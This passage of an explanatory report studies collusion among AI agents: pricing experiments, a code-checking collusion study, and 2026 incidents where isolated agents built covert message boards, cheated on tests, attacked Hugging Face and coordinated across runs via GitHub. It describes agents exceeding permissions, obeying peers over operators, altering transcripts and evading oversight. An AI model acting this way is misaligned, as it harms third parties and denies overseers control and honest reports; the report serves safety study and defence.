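| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues report prices 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so the last two columns compare each group with its own competitive price, calculated from the study's demand formula. The five-seller group counts as a failure to collude because its prices never settled, yet even the lowest of its five prices averaged about 15% above the competitive level.

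Agents can settle on a price without colluding. Two agents instructed to care only about immediate profit settled on the competitive price after 159 rounds.

Shoppers were worse off with three sellers than with two. The three agents charged $2.00, the exact price a monopoly selling all three products would charge, although they may have chosen it partly because it is a round number. With four or more sellers, prices fell and the agents took much longer to agree.

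In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, four students who couldn't talk to each other priced close to cost, while four language models in a different market stayed 23% above the competitive price. The gap may not come from the agents alone, because in the students' market the cheapest seller won every customer. Calvano and colleagues also cite newer experiments in which groups of three or four people colluded about as well as the programs in their own study.

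New entrants can also disrupt collusion. When Calvano and colleagues had an extra seller enter and leave at random, the programs' extra profit fell below 60% of the monopoly gain. Idowu and colleagues give a human example from France, where three mobile operators all avoided offering low-cost brands until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012.

Some differences between sellers reduced prices much more than others:

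| Two sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | $1.80 |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | $1.62 |
| One unable to see the other's past prices | $1.58 |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 |
| One model with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | $1.78 |

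Using models of different sizes barely lowered the price, though the agents took 458 rounds to settle. The larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually followed. Drexler's advice to make systems diverse therefore seems to apply more to goals, information and learning methods than to size.

The stability condition helps explain why hidden prices matter. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the threat of a price war is weaker:

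```
δ ≥ gain / (gain + ρ · loss)

gain = one-off gain from undercutting
loss = profit per round that a price war would destroy
```

In the two-seller example, the gain is $14,700 and the loss is $15,000. If agent 2 had only a 10% chance of noticing a cut, the minimum δ at which agent 1 would leave its price alone would rise from 0.495 to 14,700 / (14,700 + 1,500) = 0.907. This would be hard to arrange in a marketplace, because any seller can look up the prices that shoppers see, and one whose sales suddenly drop to zero can guess the reason.

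Differences between the agents protected shoppers less when Keppo and colleagues switched to GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the two-seller monopoly price of $1.92. The price fell to $2.00 when one agent was impatient and to $2.09 when one had less data, both still above the monopoly price. Prices that high also reduce the sellers' profit, so they may reflect poor judgement as well as collusion. Keppo and colleagues looked at how high and how stable prices were but did not force price cuts to see whether rivals would punish them.

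Telling the agents to avoid collusion worked far better. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents given this instruction charged $1.04, just above their $1 cost. But the sellers usually write the instructions, and they profit from high prices.

### After collusion has formed

Operators often discover collusion only after it has started. Fonseca and Normann let six groups of four students talk first and then closed the chat. The groups' prices averaged 89 out of 100 while they could talk and 67 afterwards. Groups of the same size that never talked averaged 3 in the first phase and 6 in the second, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference. But prices drifted down after the chat closed, and groups varied widely.

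The opinion models predict the same problem if a planner cuts a link too late. Once two agents hold the same opinion, cutting the link between them does not change it.

Joshua Cahyono tested other remedies on AI agents in *Sticky Collusion*. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, send each other two messages of up to 200 characters, and accept or reject each other's findings. A rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, but the logs have at least 2,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so agents that follow the rule must always reject. But agents earn points for correctly judging whether their partner's work is right, so accepting is usually rewarded. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted despite the rule.

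Each pair played until it had colluded twice. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and continued from that point several times, changing one thing each time. Cahyono used 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
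| Reward stops, with a notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New agent replaces one partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New agent replaces one partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past chat deleted, reward stops | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| All memory wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

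Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour. Memory then kept it going. Deleting only part of the memory often failed to stop the collusion, because agents could still draw on their past verdicts or private notes.

When the reward has stopped, replacing one partner looks effective only because the newcomer follows the rule. The remaining colluder still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. In an averaging model, the colluder and the newcomer would move towards each other. The GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders did accept unverified work less often, down from 88% and 100% with their old partners, but no newcomer moved towards the colluder.

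While the reward stayed in place, newcomers learned to accept and collusion often returned. Within five episodes, agents were colluding in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one colluder left, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15, while new DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that a remaining colluder made no difference. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer ran on a different model. An operator who rotates partners, as Idowu and colleagues recommend, could therefore see collusion keep returning unless the reward for it also changes.

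Cahyono also tried closing the message channel late, in a small trial with ten GPT-6-Luna histories. With the reward still in place, agents accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts. Closing the channel worked here because the agents needed a summary from their partner to justify each acceptance. Fonseca and Normann's students, by contrast, needed to talk only to agree on a price, and could then maintain it by watching each other.

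Raising the message limit so that complete logs could fit also reduced collusion. Colluding agents read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The lower limit had helped cause the collusion by making the rule impossible to follow.

This collusion was mild, since relying on a good summary is a fairly sensible response to an impossible rule. In another small trial, GPT-6-Luna colluders never lied to an auditor to protect their partners. How much collusion persisted also varied with the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, a notice that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25.

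Wiping memory may help less in a market. In a pilot with two GPT-6-Luna sellers, new agents started above the monopoly price, so replacing colluders raised prices instead of restoring competition. In another pilot, based on the double auction of Agrawal and colleagues, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and continued at the last price. Most of those prices were close to the competitive level, but sellers could use a public record to resume a cartel's price in the same way.

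## An incident in which isolated agents found a channel

The strictest communication plan lets no agent message any other. OpenAI used that plan in July 2026, when it ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

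*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

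The outside investigators had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. When they traced 100 random messages, they matched 93 to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the rest to a particular agent, so they probably missed few of the agents involved. The transcripts were far too long to read by hand, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. These agents made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some summaries were deliberately misleading. The agents under investigation had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI set the period under review, which ended on 13 July, and could redact non-public information. Most of the investigators' figures are therefore estimates.

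### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Many of these tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to reach the board.

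Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so noticed traces of other agents in the software infrastructure they shared. They turned this infrastructure into a message board. The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

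Agents had built an earlier message board during training in May. OpenAI accidentally erased it on 6 July while rebuilding infrastructure after heavy agent traffic had caused an outage. It restarted the tests the next day, and within a day agents were exchanging messages again. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. In Cahyono's code-checking experiment, wiping agents' memories ended their collusion once the reward had stopped, but erasing a message board can't remove habits that a model has learned in training.

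### How the agents organised themselves

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they believed a second check would examine how they had got each flag and disqualify cheats. They spent most of their later work trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running. None of that work improved their scores, because they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

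An agent that arrived about ten hours after the board began became its most important early organiser. It had the same impossible task as the board's founder but much more time left, so the founder passed on its notes. While it was active, the organiser sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share started at about 20% and fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators took over. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this organiser. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

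The agents also developed rules for working together, which let them put a shared resource on "hold", name an owner for it or veto each other's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get results that would help others. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or thought they had already disqualified themselves, and sometimes pressured those that hesitated. The investigators saw only a few explicit trades and noticed no agents free-riding on others' work.

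Idowu and colleagues advise rotating agents' partners to make secret bargains harder to enforce, but there were few bargains here for rotation to disrupt. Partners on the board changed constantly as some runs ended and others began, yet the work continued because the agents shared an aim and left notes for those who came after them.

### Who joined the attack, and who refused

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to learn about the imagined check. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. After one agent showed that a break-in was possible, the share rose to over 90% of the 533 agents then active. The investigators counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of these may have taken part only briefly.

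An AI classifier looked for the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
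| An assignment or agreed division of work | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, nearly all the agents joined hoping to find something that would help them cheat, and only a minority joined because another agent told them to. Many had been trying to cheat before they reached the board.

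Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and in its reasoning it treated that message as authorisation.

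Refusals were rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided not to take part, and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. OpenAI quotes agents that "walked away" from the board's activities, without saying how many. Agents could also restrain each other through the board. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another told it not to because that would be social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

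OpenAI's isolation failed to stop the agents from contacting each other, and none of them alerted a human to the attack. The investigators found between three and six that considered doing so, and some of these saw no easy way to do it. Idowu and colleagues had warned that an agent without a channel cannot report a cartel. An operator can close channels between agents and still give each agent a clearly marked way to reach human staff.

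Activity on the board fell before anyone shut it down. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. By then, the agents had also found little about the scoring system. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, after most of the decline. Losing the coordinators may have weakened the attack, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that the effect of this loss is impossible to isolate.

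The board was still there after most of its users were gone. After 13 July, a new set of agents found it and began signing their messages, as earlier users had. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after a security alert on 19 July, eleven days after the main board's first message.

### The permitted graph and the actual one

OpenAI intended the communication graph to have no links between agents. A board that 1,200 agents can all read and write links every pair of them, which makes 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 links. Actual traffic was not spread evenly across those pairs. By the investigators' strict count, about 25,000 of some 63,000 messages other than files were replies that named a sender or recipient, though any agent on the board could read them.

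Most agents never joined the board. The 1,200 that did were at most 6% of the total if OpenAI ran at least 20,000. Because the rest stayed cut off, the whole population's algebraic connectivity (λ2) would have been zero both before and after the board appeared. An operator who watched only λ2 would have missed that the 1,200 had become fully connected.

The permitted graph left out the shared infrastructure. If we add it as a point connected to every agent, the graph contains a star, like that of a coordinator with its workers. Any two agents are connected through that point if one can leave something there that the other can read. To find such paths, an operator has to include every file store, software service and website that agents can use, as well as the approved message channels. In the marketplace, a free-text field in the delivery-tracking system could connect all the sales agents,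 even if the operator blocked every direct message between them.

Most of the agents' traffic went through the main board, but the investigators also found agents exchanging files through outside services and through Hugging Face itself. Closing only the main board might therefore have led the agents to communicate elsewhere.

OpenAI had early evidence that the actual communication graph differed from the permitted one. It reports that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to a test whose agents were using a board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. Lorenz and Urbig's planner knows about and controls every meeting, whereas at OpenAI some people knew about the channel and others were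 responsible for responding to it.

### What contact caused and what it amplified

The agents on the board were alike before they exchanged any messages. Nearly all ran on the same model, and many had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written before the investigators published their findings, Anderson argues that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The high rate at which agents joined when asked is therefore partly due to which agents were on the board.

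Even perfect isolation would not have removed this common starting point. Temporarily separating agents whose views start less than ε apart cannot divide them permanently, and agents with the same update bias can drift to the same position without any contact. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during training. In May, one agent that was missing a file used a leaked Hugging Face login to search for it, apparently on its own initiative.

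However, contact greatly increased what the agents could do. Suppose an attack requires two separate discoveries, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of making each one. An isolated agent has to make both discoveries itself, while agents on a shared board can combine discoveries made by different agents.

```
chance that at least one isolated agent makes both discoveries
    = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)^700  ≈  0.07

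chance that a group with a shared board makes both
    = (1 − (1 − 0.01)^700)²      ≈  0.998
```

The attack would probably never start without the board, but with it the attack is almost certain to become possible, and all 700 agents can then join. The 1% is only an illustration, but different agents did make the discoveries behind the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some of the group's experiments were useful only to a group, because the agent that ran the experiment had shut down before the result arrived.

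The evidence that contact also made agents more willing to do harm is weaker. Some agents cited their peers as a reason to continue, and some put the group's projects ahead of their own tasks. But the investigators selected transcripts of agents that had used the board. They had no comparison group given the same impossible tasks without a board, so we don't know how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face or another company on their own. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without a board would help show whether contact made a difference.

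The speed at which agents joined doesn't settle the matter either. Participation jumped after a discovery, which looks more like the choice between two options that De Marzo and colleagues modelled than like gradual averaging. In their model, both bias and the number of supporters affect the choice. News of a successful break-in would have made the attack more appealing at the same time as more agents joined it.

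### What OpenAI changed

Early on 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It later removed the whole shared service from its research environment. It is now building more isolated sandboxes and restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach from inside them. These steps bring the actual communication links between agents closer to the permitted ones.

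OpenAI also prepared for agents to find other channels. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate with hindsight, and a new kind of incident would be harder to catch. OpenAI is also writing rules that would make unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, a reason to alert senior staff.

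OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. Stopping or asking for help may give agents less reason to look for secret channels, since so many turned to the board because their tasks were impossible.

The models probably learned to build such channels from OpenAI's training. OpenAI teaches models to work together through an official messaging tool, and it believes that some then tried to do the same where they had no such tool. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An operator that trains agents to cooperate over permitted links may therefore have to work harder to stop them from using any others.

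In a later test, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. A more demanding version of the test would also show the agents a board full of messages from other agents that had already broken the rules.

### Agents that met through a public website

A smaller case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July 2026, with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used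 them.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they could reach each other without breaking out of their sandboxes. The sandboxes had no direct links, but the agents could all use the same public website. A message on such a site can act as a one-way link from an earlier run to a later one. In Jadbabaie and colleagues' model, one-way links are enough for a leader who never listens to bring followers to its own opinion. Running agents one after another therefore does not isolate them unless the operator also removes what each one leaves behind.

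Little of the harm that AISI's agents attempted came from contact between them. Agents running Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions, and most of these were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code.

AISI warns against generalising from so few events. It had switched off the developers' usual safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. Impossible tasks may therefore have contributed to both incidents, although some of AISI's agents broke the rules even with the instructions they needed. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert. It has since begun tightening internet access, building monitors that can block actions during a run, and checking that agents can solve each task as intended.
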